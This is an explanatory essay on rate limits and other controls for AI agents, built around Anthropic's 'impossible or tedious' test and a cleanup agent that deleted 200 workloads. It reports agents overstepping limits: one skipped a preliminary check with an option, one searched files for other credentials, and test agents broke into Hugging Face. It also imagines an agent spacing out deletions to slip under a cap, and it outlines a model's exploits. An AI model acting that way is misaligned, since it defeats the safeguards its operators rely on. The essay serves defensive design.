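# Limiting how often an AI agent may act, and when a rate limit is a real barrier

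## What it means to limit how often an AI agent acts

An AI agent is a program built on an AI model that chooses and carries out actions through tools, with little or no approval of each step. The people who run an agent can restrict what it may touch, for example by giving it access to only one mailbox or by letting it read but not delete. They can also restrict how often it may act, for instance by allowing it twenty emails an hour. Engineers call this a rate limit. Web services have long used rate limits to keep a single user from overloading their machines. Security guidance from 2025 and 2026 recommends them for AI agents partly to contain the harm when an agent errs or an attacker takes it over.

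### How an agent acts

The model inside an agent only produces text. A developer gives it descriptions of some tools, and the model writes a request that names a tool and the values to pass to it. Ordinary software around the model reads the request, runs the tool and returns the result to the model, which then writes its next request. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) gives a similar description of an autonomous agent, in which a language model plans over several steps and a local memory helps it operate the tools.

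Will Velida, a software developer, built a small agent of this kind to query his own health data. *Preventing Tool Misuse in AI Agents*, his article about it, explains that the agent has twelve tools and that the model (Anthropic's Claude) decides which one to call and with what parameters. Each call is a web request to a gateway, a component outside the agent that its actions must pass through and that can refuse them. The request carries a key, and if Velida revokes the key, every call fails at once.

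The key is a credential, and an agent can do whatever its credentials allow. Anthropic gives some agents their own single-purpose accounts, while others work under the credentials of an employee who answers for the outcome (Clinton, 2026, *Zero risk isn't the job*). Neither arrangement guarantees that the agent is working for its owner. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in an email or a web page, and the agent reads them and follows them instead of the user's. The credential stays valid throughout, so the gateway receives a familiar key and a request for a permitted operation.

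To apply a permission, the gateway needs to know only which agent is making the request, which operation it is requesting, and on which resource. While the permission stands, identical requests get the same answer. To apply a rate limit, the gateway also needs a record of the agent's earlier requests. A request that is allowed at 9:00 may be refused at 9:05 because of what the agent did in between.

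Someone also has to choose the limit. It is usually clear from an email agent's task whether it needs permission to delete messages, but much less clear whether it needs to send twenty emails an hour or two hundred. A limit low enough to hamper an attacker may also hamper legitimate work on a busy day.

An expiry date on a credential differs from a rate limit because it limits how long an agent has access, not how many times the agent uses it. Cloudflare's *The Agent Access Model* asks for single-task credentials that expire when the task ends. Even if the task takes only ten minutes, the agent can use the credential many times.

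### From least privilege to least agency

Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder gave a classic statement of the older of the two restrictions in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). One of their design principles, "least privilege", is that every program and every user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. Their main reason was to limit the damage a program can do when it goes wrong.

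The principle is much the same when applied to agents. Microsoft's *Least privilege for AI agents* (2026) tells administrators to draw boundaries by resource (which workspace or site), by data (which collection, at what level of sensitivity) and by operation (read, write, export, administer). These are all permissions in the sense above, and none of them limits how many times an agent may act.

"Least agency" is the newer term. It comes from OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, whose lists of top security risks many developers use as checklists. OWASP (2025) published its list for agents, the *Top 10 for Agentic Applications for 2026*, on 9 December 2025. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, recall that the project had already written about "excessive agency" in AI systems and felt it had to go deeper. The second risk on the new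 list is tool misuse, in which an agent uses a legitimate tool in a harmful way while staying within its permissions. Least privilege alone can address this only by taking the tool away.

Two secondhand descriptions of OWASP's principle of least agency cover an agent's autonomy but don't mention how often it acts. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* (2025) describes the principle as granting agents only the minimum autonomy that safe, bounded tasks require. ThreatLocker, a security vendor, takes it to mean avoiding unnecessary autonomy, particularly where agentic behaviour adds no value.

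OWASP's countermeasures for tool misuse, which Velida reproduces, include limits on how often an agent may act. Under the heading "Least Agency and Least Privilege for Tools", OWASP calls for a profile of each tool that covers "scopes, maximum rate, and egress allowlists" (the last are lists of outside addresses that a tool may contact). Another countermeasure is a checkpoint before each tool runs, which enforces rate limits among other things. Another, "Adaptive Tool Budgeting", calls for ceilings on cost, rate or tokens, the units of text by which model providers charge. OWASP thus recommends rate limits as a way of applying least agency to tools, but the principle, as these accounts describe it, does not require them.

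The drafting history supports this. An early version of the tool-misuse entry, Gaurav M and Goodman's *Update ASI02_Tool_Misuse_and_Exploitation .md*, had a countermeasure called "Least Privilege for Tools" that covered only scope and permissions. The draft did list a risk related to frequency, that planning agents might repeatedly call expensive services. The maximum rate and the words "least agency" were added to that countermeasure later.

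Anthropic went further in its 2026 guide for companies that deploy agents by including frequency in its definition of least agency. Anthropic's *Zero Trust for AI agents* (2026), which announces the guide, warns that traditional access controls will not stop agents from misusing legitimate permissions. Notes on the guide, titled *Zero Trust for AI Agents*, record that least agency covers "what each agent tool can do, how often, and where", and the compliance company Sprinto gives the same wording in its summary. Yet the examples in the notes are all permissions: read-only queries for a database tool, and no right to send or delete for an email summariser. Two months later Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, referred his readers to the same guide but explained least agency as granting the narrowest capability that still completes the task, again leaving out how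 often an agent may act.

No single standard governs the term, according to the glossary of NHIMG, which publishes a journal on the identities of software and AI agents. Some teams apply it only to permissions to execute, while others extend it to planning, memory and delegation. Some people see no need for a new principle. The commentary *Zero Trust, Zero Citations* holds that the established tactics, including least privilege, still apply when a new technology arrives.

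That objection partly holds for the usual examples. The wiki page *Least Agency Principle* argues that an agent with read access to all email can forward and archive messages with no further access. In a well-designed mail system, forwarding requires permission to send, so the example mostly shows that the permissions were too coarse. The objection is weaker for frequency, because an agent whose task requires permission to send email can use that permission to send one message or ten thousand.

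The same wiki page uses a distinction from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, between agency (the range of actions open to a system) and autonomy (how far it decides and acts without a human). Frequency fits neither very well, but it is connected to autonomy. When a person approves every step, that person's working speed limits how often the agent can act. Removing the person also removes that limit, whether or not anyone intended it. An organisation that reads least agency as a rule about autonomy could give an agent narrow tools, let it use them freely, and never set a limit on how often it acts.

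### Windows, buckets and caps

The simplest rate limit is a fixed window. Under a limit of twenty actions an hour, the gateway counts the agent's actions within each clock hour, refuses any after the twentieth, and resets the count to zero on the hour. A well-known flaw is that the agent can take forty actions within moments, twenty just before ten o'clock and twenty just after. A sliding window prevents this by counting the actions in the sixty minutes before each request, but the gateway must then record when each action happened.

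A token bucket works differently. (The tokens here are permits, and have nothing to do with units of text.) The bucket holds at most b permits. Each action uses one up, and new ones arrive at a steady rate r until the bucket is full. When it is empty, the gateway refuses the action or makes it wait. This is a refilling limit in its plainest form, since the allowance returns as time passes, and it has an exact bound. At the start of any period of length T the bucket contains at most b permits, and during the period at most rT arrive. Every action costs one permit, so:

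actions in time T ≤ b + rT

If b = 20 and r = 20 an hour, the agent can take at most 20 + 10 = 30 actions in half an hour and 20 + 480 = 500 in a day. Over long periods, the burst b hardly matters. Cutting b from 20 to 1 lowers the daily limit only to 481, whereas halving r lowers it to 260. Over a few minutes, b makes up nearly all of the limit.

The formula also implies that an agent needs a time of at least (n − b)/r to take n actions, when n is larger than b. For 1,000 actions under this limit, that is 49 hours.

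A total cap does not refill until someone with authority resets it. Velida suggests one for his own agent, which he had not yet built: twenty tool calls per conversation, after which the tools return an error. The cap is then the most actions the agent can take, however long it keeps trying. On its own, though, a total cap does not limit pace, so the agent can use the entire allowance at once. The table gives the most actions that can pass under each kind of limit.

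| Limit | Within moments | In half an hour | In a day | In 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed window, 20 an hour | 40 | 40 | 500 | 14,420 |
| Token bucket, b = 20, r = 20 an hour | 20 | 30 | 500 | 14,420 |
| Total cap of 500 | 500 | 500 | 500 | 500 |

The fixed window reaches 500 in a day because a 24-hour period that begins just before the hour touches 25 windows. After the first few hours it limits the agent as well as the bucket does, but the total allowed under either keeps growing. An operator worried about both a sudden burst and a slow leak can combine a bucket with a total cap, and the tighter limit will apply at each moment.

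A spending cap limits money instead of the number of actions. A ten-dollar cap allows a thousand calls at one cent each, or two calls at five dollars each. The budget can refill on a schedule, as a daily budget does, or stay spent until someone adds money. AWS recommends automatic cutoffs on both the number of steps and the running cost of a session. It also recommends a separate cap on tool calls, because each call incurs a charge for the outside service and another for the model to process the result. AWS suggests throttling as well, which slows the agent as a daily budget runs low instead of stopping it abruptly.

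None of these counts limits an agent much unless the size of each action is also capped. Velida's tools for paging through records return at most 50 at a time, so his twenty calls would yield at most 1,000 records per conversation. Without the cap on page size, an agent could retrieve every record in a single call, despite the limit of twenty.

### Whom the limit protects

A rate limit can serve the operator of a server or the person paying for the agent's usage, and a number that suits one may be useless to the other. The operator sets a limit based on how much load the server can handle, while the payer sets one based on how much they can afford. Velida imagines an attacker who talks his agent into fetching a hundred years of data, which would put a heavy load on his gateway and run up his bill with the model provider.

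People affected by an agent's actions also need a limit to protect them. Galileo's *OWASP ASI02* describes an agent that looks up client records for the staff who manage those clients. Its first defence is a permission that lets each member of staff reach only the clients on their own list. Its second is a cap on database queries per session, which is there to protect the clients rather than to control load or cost. The cap prevents an attacker from extracting records in bulk even if someone has set the permission wrongly.

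Limits made for the first two purposes often fail at the third. Suppose a mail service comfortably handles 1,000 requests a minute and sets its limit there. An agent under an attacker's control could write to every one of a company's 10,000 customers in ten minutes without straining the server. A spending cap is no better at stopping actions that are cheap to carry out but do a lot of damage. Deleting a database, for example, may cost the payer a fraction of a cent.

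Specialists disagree about what kind of control a rate limit is when it is used for protection. Galileo labels its query cap preventative. Sotiropoulos, who co-leads OWASP's work on agents, counts rate limits among the controls on blast radius, the damage possible if an agent errs or is taken over, but lists them under detection, next to monitoring and logs. Anthropic's guide classifies controls by whether they make an attack impossible or merely tedious, and puts rate limits in the second group. The bound b + rT supports either reading, because it is a firm ceiling for any fixed period but rises without limit as the period grows. Is a rate limit a barrier, which keeps a stated harm below a stated size whatever the agent tries, or is it friction, which only makes the attack slower or more expensive?

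## The view that rate limits only slow an attacker down

People who call rate limits friction are thinking mainly of an attacker's patience. A limit of twenty attempts an hour may deter a person, who gets tired and has other things to do, but a program can make twenty attempts every hour for weeks.

### Impossible or just tedious

In its May 2026 guide, Anthropic turned this view into a test, which is to ask whether a security control makes an attack impossible or just tedious. The notes *Zero Trust for AI Agents* quote the guide's reasoning that tedious controls degrade against an AI attacker with "unlimited patience and near-zero per-attempt cost". According to the notes, the public file contains eight of the guide's 34 pages.

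Rate limits are one of four examples of tedious controls in the notes. Extra hops force an intruder to pass through several machines before reaching the valuable one. A service on a non-standard port has an unexpected port number, so an attacker has to scan the machine to find it. A login code sent by SMS adds a step, but an attacker can trick the user into reading the code out. All four leave a way in for anyone prepared to do enough work.

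The controls that pass the test include credentials bound to hardware, which are useless to a thief who copies them to another machine. Tokens that expire also pass, as does cryptographic identity, where an agent must prove it holds a secret key. The clearest case is a missing network path. If nothing connects an agent's machine to the payroll database, every attempt to reach the database fails, however many the agent makes. A rate limit can't offer this because it is designed to let some attempts through.

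Anthropic therefore advises removing a capability, when in doubt, instead of throttling it. An attacker who controls an email-summarising agent for a year can send about 175,000 messages if the agent may send twenty an hour, but none if it has no permission to send. Without that permission, there is also no need to count messages or work out the right limit.

Some readers interpret the advice more strictly than Anthropic worded it. The same notes suggest using expiring tokens and narrower credentials, and removing network paths, instead of relying on rate limits. Abrams (2026), in *Using Microsegmentation to Contain Autonomous AI Agents*, predicts that rate limits "will eventually fail" against an automated attacker. He writes for Akamai, which sells a product for closing off network paths. According to Pomerium's *Understanding Anthropic's Zero Trust for AI Agents Guide*, the guide no longer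 accepts controls that offer only friction, even at the entry level. That standard still allows a rate limit alongside a stronger control.

The test is also hard to apply. The Identity Defined Security Alliance's *Enforcing Anthropic’s Zero Trust for AI Agents Framework* groups credential rotation and network segmentation (dividing a network into separate zones) with rate limits as controls that create friction. Yet Anthropic approves of similar measures, namely tokens that expire and network paths that don't exist. Whether a control is a barrier depends largely on how thoroughly someone implements it. Coarse network zones, for example, leave many internal paths open, most of which a rule for each program would close.

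Expiring tokens are also a doubtful case. Many are bearer tokens, which work for whoever holds them, so a thief can use one until it expires. The commentary *Anthropic's Zero Trust for AI Agents Sets the Right Test* argues that bearer tokens fail the test in Anthropic's guide, even though the guide includes them in its baseline.

An expiry time also does nothing to slow the thief down before the token expires. Suppose a stolen token lasts an hour and the gateway applies the token bucket described earlier, with a burst of 20 and a refill of 20 an hour. The thief can take at most 40 actions before the stolen token expires, provided they can't get another one. Without the bucket, they can take as many as the server can handle. Replacing the rate limit with an expiring token, as the notes suggest, would remove the 40-action limit.

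### The work factor

The idea behind the test is much older than AI agents. Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper, which gave the classic statement of least privilege, also discussed the "work factor", a principle from physical security of comparing the resources needed to get round a mechanism with those of a potential attacker.

Their example is a password of four letters, of which there are 26⁴ = 456,976. An attacker who has to type each one at a terminal, at ten seconds a try, would need 53 days without a break to get through the list, and one might consider the password adequate. A large computer that tries a million passwords a second gets through the list in less than half a second, so the same password is then only a minor barrier.

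Anthropic's test is the limiting case of this comparison, in which the attacker has unlimited resources. An attacker with endless patience, whose attempts use almost no resources, can get past any defence that takes a finite amount of work to defeat, so the only defences left are those that no amount of work will defeat.

But the password example also supports rate limits, because the password was adequate as a result of the terminal being slow. If a server accepts only twenty guesses an hour, the fast computer can guess no faster than a typist, and trying the full list takes about 2.6 years. A rate limit is thus one way to raise the work factor, and the size of the increase depends on how many attempts the attack needs.

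Saltzer and Schroeder doubted that the principle applied well to computers. Against many protection mechanisms, an attacker cannot succeed by working through a list of possibilities, and instead has to wait for a hardware failure or search for a mistake in the implementation. They thought it very difficult to estimate how long either would take. Anthropic's researchers have since published the cost of some searches for such mistakes.

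### What Mythos Preview got past

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026. The researchers placed a program and its source code in a container with no internet connection, asked the model to find a security flaw, and let it experiment. Many copies of the model worked in parallel, each on a different file. The researchers also had the model write exploits, which are programs that use a flaw to break in.

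Mythos Preview wrote some exploits in hours that expert testers said would have taken them weeks. Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, made several hundred attempts to exploit a set of flaws in the Firefox browser and produced a working exploit twice. When the researchers repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced 181 working exploits.

One of the exploits is an example of this tedious work. The model found a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that lets anyone on the internet take control of a machine running a particular file-sharing service. The attack needed more than 1,000 bytes of instructions, but each request could hold only 200, so the model split them across six requests.

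The attacker also had to supply a value that depended on the server's identity and start time. Trying every possibility would have taken up to four billion guesses. Mythos Preview found that, on servers running a newer version of the service, a single request would reveal nearly all the necessary information, leaving only a few guesses. A rate limit would have ruled out four billion guesses, but it would hardly have delayed the attack the model found.

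The model did less well against Linux. It found many flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the system, that an attacker could trigger from another machine, but even after several thousand scans it could not turn any of those flaws into a working attack. Carlini and colleagues attribute this to the kernel's layers of defence. In the FreeBSD case, the usual protections happened not to cover the vulnerable code. The cases involve different flaws, so they are not a controlled comparison, but they fit the idea that some defences hold up much better than others.

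Carlini and colleagues concluded that defences whose value comes mainly from friction "may become considerably weaker" against attackers who use such models. They think hard barriers remain important, and they give two examples. KASLR places the kernel's code and data at random positions in memory, so an attacker who can write to memory does not know where to write. W^X allows a region of memory to be writable or executable but never both, which stops an attacker from writing new code there and running it.

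Yet Mythos Preview did get past KASLR when it already had an ordinary user's access to a Linux machine. It used one flaw to read memory and locate its targets, and another to overwrite them. The researchers have nearly a dozen examples in which the model combined two, three or four flaws to take full control. If "impossible" means that no attacker ever gets through, KASLR fails the test. It is still a hard barrier because repeating the same blind write is a poor way past it, and the attacker generally needs another flaw. This standard is less strict than Anthropic's later test, but an ordinary rate limit still doesn't meet it, since the attacker only has to wait.

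Others have checked parts of this account. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Britain's AI Security Institute judged the model a step up from earlier leading models and found a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. In *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, the research organisation Epoch AI also found a big jump in the ability to exploit weaknesses in code. These findings support the claim about the model's skill, which is narrower than the claim about friction.

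None of Anthropic's bug-hunting experiments tested a rate limit. The model worked on its own copy of the software, where a defender could not have slowed it down. The obstacle it overcame was the amount of work required, which a faster worker finishes sooner. A rate limit makes an attacker wait, and skill shortens the wait only if it reduces the number of attempts, as it did with FreeBSD. Showing that rate limits are weak in general would also require evidence that attackers will wait.

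An incident from July 2026 offers some evidence that agents persist against a live target. Agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Lorica (2026), in *I keep thinking about these 17,600 attempts*, notes that investigators reconstructed around 17,600 of the agents' actions over four and a half days. Lorica argues more broadly that a person has limited time and attention, whereas an agent loses little by abandoning a failed attempt and trying something else.

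The agents averaged about 160 actions an hour, slow enough not to trigger many of the limits designed to protect a server from overload. A single limit of twenty an hour across all those actions would have stretched them over more than five weeks. We can't tell from four and a half days of activity whether the agents would have kept going that long, or whether anyone would have let them.

### Attempts cost money

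*Zero Trust, Zero Citations*, a commentary, objects to Anthropic's premise of near-zero cost because even a patient attacker has to pay for a model. The writer regularly reaches usage limits while experimenting with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and then has to pay more to continue. Attackers have finite budgets too. The writer still concedes that the premise is "probably true enough" for now and calls the test the most useful thing in the guide, but complains that the guide cites no sources, so readers cannot check where the claim of near-zero cost comes from.

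Carlini and colleagues published figures that make the objection more precise. They ran their search on OpenBSD, another operating system, about a thousand times for under $20,000, an average of less than $20 a run. The run that found the most serious flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed, so an attacker would have to budget for the whole search. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg, a widely used video-processing program, cost roughly $10,000.

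A petty thief would notice these costs, but a criminal group that expects to steal millions barely would. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended comparing the cost of an attack with a potential attacker's resources, and the result differs from one attacker to the next.

The cost of each working exploit is falling, though. Mythos Preview produced about ninety times as many working Firefox exploits as Opus 4.6. If both models made a similar number of attempts, Mythos Preview needed about one-ninetieth as many for each success. It may cost more to run, but it would have to cost about ninety times as much per attempt to cancel out the gain.

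Cheaper models are catching up as well. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that Aisle, a security company, replicated many of Anthropic's published examples with smaller, cheaper, publicly available models. The article uses this to question how large an advance Mythos Preview is. If Aisle's result holds up, the capability is available for less money, which makes defenses that rely on the cost of attempts less effective. The result is weaker evidence that these models can find new flaws, since a flaw is easier to find once somebody has published it.

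Another problem with the objection is that "attempt" can mean two things. It can mean a run in which a model reads code to look for a flaw, which costs dollars, or a single request to a server, such as one password guess, which costs almost nothing. An attacker who already has a list of passwords can try them with an ordinary script, without a model. A rate limit applies to the requests. The script uses no tokens while it waits for its next allowance, so the limit makes the attack take longer but adds very little to its cost.

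The objection is stronger where the model has to generate reasoning before each request, because every failed attempt then uses tokens. Even so, the rate limit only spreads out token use that would happen without it.

### The attacker and one's own agent

Anthropic's guide appears inconsistent about rate limits. It recommends least agency, which it defines to include limiting how often a tool may act, but under its test, rate limits are among the controls that degrade.

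Other writers have adopted both positions. The commentary *Anthropic's Zero Trust Agents* lists least agency among the guide's strongest controls and also predicts that friction-based controls will erode, because attackers can repeat low-effort attempts at scale. It describes least agency as limiting what agents can do and leaves out how often they act, which avoids the conflict between the two positions.

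The two positions are easier to reconcile when it is clear who is being limited. An outsider guessing passwords needs to succeed only once. A limit on guesses controls how soon that happens and has no effect afterward. The outsider can also choose when to try and where to connect from.

A company's own agent already has a valid key and permission to act. If it starts sending harmful emails, each one adds to the damage, so a limit on emails restricts how much damage it can do in an hour. The company also decides which gateway the agent has to go through. Someone can therefore consistently think that rate limits are poor at keeping attackers out and still want one on the agent's email.

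But this reconciliation is incomplete, because an attacker can take over the agent. The attacker then has the agent's permissions and an outsider's patience, and can stay under the limit until someone notices. In its announcement of the guide, also titled *Zero Trust for AI Agents*, Anthropic warns that monitoring has to account for attacks "designed to succeed through persistence rather than exploitation". Copying a few customer records an hour through a permitted tool would be one such attack. Distinguishing outsiders from agents also doesn't help when a single action is enough to cause the harm.

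Existing rate limits may not suit agents well. Cloudflare cautions that limits tuned for human activity may react too slowly to software working at machine speed. A company that applies limits designed for its staff to an agent may not have decided how often the agent should act.

Anthropic's preference for removing capabilities suggests a better way to reconcile the two positions, in which the company first removes whatever the agent doesn't need. Abrams applies this to networks, arguing that if an agent has no absolute business need to reach a database, there should be no path to it. His advice is hard to fault in that case, but an agent that does need the database must have a path to it, and a control that removes paths cannot restrict how the agent uses this one.

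Abrams himself describes an attack that shows this problem. An attacker tricks an agent into fetching customer data with one permitted tool and emailing it out with another. Identity checks don't catch this, because the agent is allowed to use both tools. Abrams recommends isolating the systems that send data out from those that store it. That works if the agent has no reason to combine them. But an agent whose job is to write to customers about their accounts needs both the data and the email tool, so isolating them would stop its work.

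The case against rate limits is therefore strongest when a company uses one to avoid deciding whether an agent needs a capability, and weaker when the agent does need it. If an agent's job requires sending email, the company can narrow the permission, for instance by allowing only addresses already on file, but the agent must still be able to send some email. Anthropic's test offers little help with those remaining emails, because the agent would be useless if it couldn't send any.

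When an attacker uses someone else's agent, the attacker also avoids the cost of each attempt, because the company running the agent pays for the tokens. The attacker can keep trying for as long as the company keeps paying, which is one reason some engineers want a budget that the company sets and the agent cannot raise.

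## The view that a limit set outside the agent caps the damage

Sachin Malhotra (2026) argues for a budget of this kind in *Give the Agent a Budget, Not a Token*, where "token" means a credential. He works at Anthropic, whose guide lists rate limits among the tedious controls, and his team maintains the systems engineers use to test and merge code. He presented the argument at the AI Engineer World's Fair conference. The argument starts from an accident that involved no attacker.

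### Two hundred deletions in 90 seconds

An agent was cleaning up a cluster, a group of machines that run programs for many engineers. It listed the running programs it judged no longer useful and prepared to delete them. It selected them with a chain of commands, each working on the output of the one before. One command produced no output, and the filter that should have narrowed the selection disappeared, so the selection matched every program running on the cluster.

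The agent then deleted about 200 workloads in 90 seconds, disrupting the work of roughly 20 engineers. Some of the workloads were long training jobs. Malhotra says some of these jobs may not have saved their progress, so it is unclear how much work the engineers lost for good.

The agent was using Malhotra's credentials, and he had permission to delete these workloads, so a permission check would have approved every deletion. SMS's *Preventing Destructive Automation in Kubernetes Part 2* describes the same gap in Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs on clusters. A program may have permission to delete a storage volume even though nobody intended that particular deletion.

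The same mistake happens in ordinary software. Google's *Postmortem Culture* describes an incident in which engineers retried a failed attempt to retire one rack of servers. The first attempt had already processed the machines, so the second produced an empty list. Because of a bug, the software treated the empty list as "no filter" instead of "no machines", and within minutes it had erased the disks of every server of that type worldwide. Google attributes the damage to the bug combined with "insufficient rate limits". Reinstalling the machines took two days, although few users noticed because Google had enough spare capacity elsewhere.

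Accidents like this make up a substantial share of failures in large systems. In *Design for Recovery*, Joyner, McCune and colleagues describe an internal analysis of Google's outages from 2015 to 2018. A meaningful fraction of those outages, though not most, came from one person acting alone without any safety check. An agent with a person's credentials can make the same kinds of error much faster.

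### Why Malhotra would not remove the permission

The obvious remedy is to stop the agent from deleting anything, and Anthropic's guide also advises withholding a capability when a company is in doubt about it. Malhotra objects that the agent will eventually need to delete something for a good reason, and a person will then have to go back to pressing Enter for it.

That person may not be much of a safeguard. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users of its programming agent approve 93% of permission requests, and over time they stop paying close attention to them. The figure doesn't measure how many approvals were mistakes, and most of the requests may have been harmless. But a request to clean up unused workloads sounds routine, and if the agent had put the whole deletion in one command, a single careless approval would have covered all 200.

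A narrower permission is a better alternative. If the agent could have deleted only Malhotra's own workloads, most of the other engineers would have lost nothing. This is ordinary least privilege, and the incident happened partly because someone gave the agent broader access than it needed. But the same bug could have deleted all of Malhotra's workloads, and some cleanup agents have to work on resources that several people share. Malhotra also wants the operator to decide how many workloads the agent may delete, how quickly it may delete them, what it can undo, and who will notice.

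### The delete cap

After the incident, a team neighbouring Malhotra's built a limit on deletions, according to AI Engineer's *Sachin Malhotra*. The team used an admission webhook, a program that Kubernetes calls after checking the requester's permissions but before storing a change. If the webhook rejects the request, Kubernetes stops processing it and returns an error, as iximiuz Labs' *Tutorial on Kubernetes* explains.

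The webhook allows a fixed number of deletions per hour for each kind of resource in each namespace. A namespace is a named section of a cluster, which may belong to one person or a team. While the agent stays within the allowance, nobody has to approve its deletions. Once the allowance is used up, the webhook rejects further deletions until it returns. Because the allowance returns, the agent's operator doesn't need to request wider access whenever there is more to clean up.

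People sometimes have a good reason to exceed the limit, so the team included a bypass, but it will not activate inside an agent session. The agent can only ask a person to run the command. The agent in the incident was using Malhotra's credentials, so a bypass that checked only those credentials would have worked for the agent too. The restriction depends on the system recognising an agent session, which Malhotra addresses with an identity that the agent cannot choose.

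Google has used a similar arrangement for its datacenters since 2009. *Help protect your datacenters with safety constraints* (Perot and Schulman, 2018) describes a central service that maintenance software queries before it reboots or retires a machine. Each query specifies the machine and the proposed action, and the service returns a yes or no with a reason. One rule might allow the software to retire at most 1% of a datacenter's load balancers (machines that distribute incoming traffic) in an hour.

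Perot and Schulman's reason for a central service is also the best general argument for the delete cap. They compare the disk erasure with another incident, in which a script for retiring old network switches began to match all of Google's load balancers because the underlying data had changed. The two incidents had different causes, but in both the software acted on far too many machines. Fixing the empty-list bug does nothing about the changed data. A limit on how many machines the software may retire in an hour limits the damage from both, and from bugs that nobody has found yet.

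This is a considerable advantage with an agent, because its operator can't list in advance every way a model might misunderstand a task. The webhook adds up deletions and compares the total with a limit, without evaluating the agent's reasoning. Nothing the agent writes in its request changes that total, even when an attacker has altered what the agent asks for by planting instructions in a web page.

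Unlike a rate limit, a classifier has to interpret each action. In the auto mode that Anthropic describes, a classifier decides whether Claude Code may carry out a risky command without asking the user. In a test on 52 real actions that went beyond what users wanted, it let 17% through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it had identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as something the user had consented to. A rate limit avoids this error because it only counts actions, but it can't tell a good deletion from a bad one, so it permits the first harmful deletions and may later refuse harmless ones.

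### What the cap would have saved

Malhotra gives no figure for the cap, but he estimates that a rate limit would have stopped the agent after a few tens of workloads. For illustration, take the token bucket from earlier, with a burst of 20 and a refill of 20 an hour, and suppose that all 200 workloads share one allowance. At the speed of the incident, the agent would use up the burst in nine seconds. The most it could delete in 90 seconds, or 0.025 hours, is:

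20 + 20 × 0.025 = 20.5

The agent can't delete half a workload, so it deletes 20, and 180 are still running when the original incident would have ended. A new permit arrives every three minutes, or 20 an hour, so if the agent keeps trying, it deletes the last workload after (200 − 20)/20 = 9 hours.

The calculation depends only on the bucket's two settings and on every deletion passing through the counter, so the limit bounds the pace of deletion whatever the agent's reasons. It does not bound the total, so if nobody steps in during those nine hours, the engineers lose the same 200 workloads as before.

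Whether the agent gets that far depends on what it does after a refusal. A simple script that goes through its list once would make 20 deletions, receive 180 errors and stop. The cap would have permanently prevented 90% of the deletions without anyone intervening. A script that retries each failed deletion would eventually complete the list. An agent could do either, because its next step depends on the model's response to the error.

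The cap's protection also depends on how workloads are divided among namespaces, because the webhook counts deletions separately in each one. The incident affected about 20 engineers. If each had ten workloads in a separate namespace, the agent would have had 20 separate allowances of 20, enough for 400 deletions at once, and the cap would not have saved any workloads. If all 200 workloads had been in one shared namespace, the cap would have saved 180 of them in the first 90 seconds. An operator can add a second limit on the agent's total deletions across all namespaces. A stricter preventive measure in Google's account forbids any single operation from affecting servers across such boundaries.

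Some evidence from practice suggests that measures like these work. Three years after the disk erasure, a number of Google's servers of the same type went out of service in a similar incident. Google says its earlier fixes dramatically reduced the extent and speed of the second incident. Those fixes included other safety checks, so the improvement can't be credited to rate limits alone. Perot and Schulman say their service has prevented many outages, but they don't give a count or a comparison with what would have happened without it.

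After an accident in its storage service, Amazon limited the total number of servers a tool could remove as well as the pace. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption* (2017) explains that an employee following an established procedure entered one input incorrectly and removed many more servers than intended. The service took more than four hours to recover fully. AWS changed the tool to remove servers more slowly and to block any removal that would leave part of the service below its minimum capacity. Waiting doesn't lower that minimum, so an employee can't get around it by removing servers slowly.

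A minimum works well for servers because one server can usually replace another. It would help Malhotra's colleagues less. If half the workloads had to keep running, an agent could still destroy 100 of them, and an engineer who lost a training job would not be helped by the survival of someone else's.

### Mistakes and persistence

The case for rate limits as friction assumes an attacker who wants something and will wait for it. Malhotra's agent was only trying to tidy up, and was wrong about which workloads to remove. An agent in that position has no reason to spread its deletions over a night to avoid notice, or to look for a way of deleting that the webhook doesn't count. The refusals also give its operator a chance to discover the mistake, since 180 of them are strange for a routine cleanup.

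Joyner and colleagues draw a similar distinction between accidental errors, which people make with good intentions, and malicious actions, which are meant to subvert a system's controls. They add that automation without a safety check can cause changes so sudden and dramatic that they look like an attack. A mistake and an attack may do identical damage in the first 90 seconds, and the difference appears when the webhook starts to refuse requests.

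This reply to the friction view is persuasive for plain mistakes, but a well-meaning agent can still be persistent. Anthropic separates honest mistakes, where the agent misjudges what an action will affect, from overeager behaviour, where it understands the user's goal but goes further than the user would approve. Its internal incident log contains several examples of overeager behaviour. In one, a deployment command failed a preliminary check, and the agent reran it with an option that skipped the check. In another, an agent that couldn't log in began searching configuration files for other credentials.

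Neither agent was hostile, yet both treated an obstacle as a problem to solve. An overeager cleanup agent might treat a delete cap the same way. It could read that it had reached the limit, write a small program to delete one workload every three minutes, and report the next morning that the cleanup was complete. The team that built the cap made the bypass unavailable to agents, but an agent could still finish the deletions by spacing them out.

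Auto mode has a rule that would help here. If the classifier denies three actions in a row, or 20 in total during a session, Claude Code stops the model and asks the user. If no user is there, it ends the process.

An operator could apply the same rule to refusals from the webhook. In the example, the agent would make 20 deletions in nine seconds, receive three refusals in the next second or two, and stop. The total would stay at 20 even if the agent would otherwise have retried all night. The rule would also interrupt a legitimate cleanup of 30 workloads, but the delay is minor if someone is available to check the list and let the agent continue.

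### When the agent works against the limit

The remaining two causes on Anthropic's list are prompt injection and a misaligned model, meaning one that pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic wrote in March 2026 that it was not seeing misaligned models in practice. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, as described earlier, so an operator would be unwise to plan only for honest mistakes. Google gives the general advice that a company that can't keep out every adversary should limit the damage an intruder can do.

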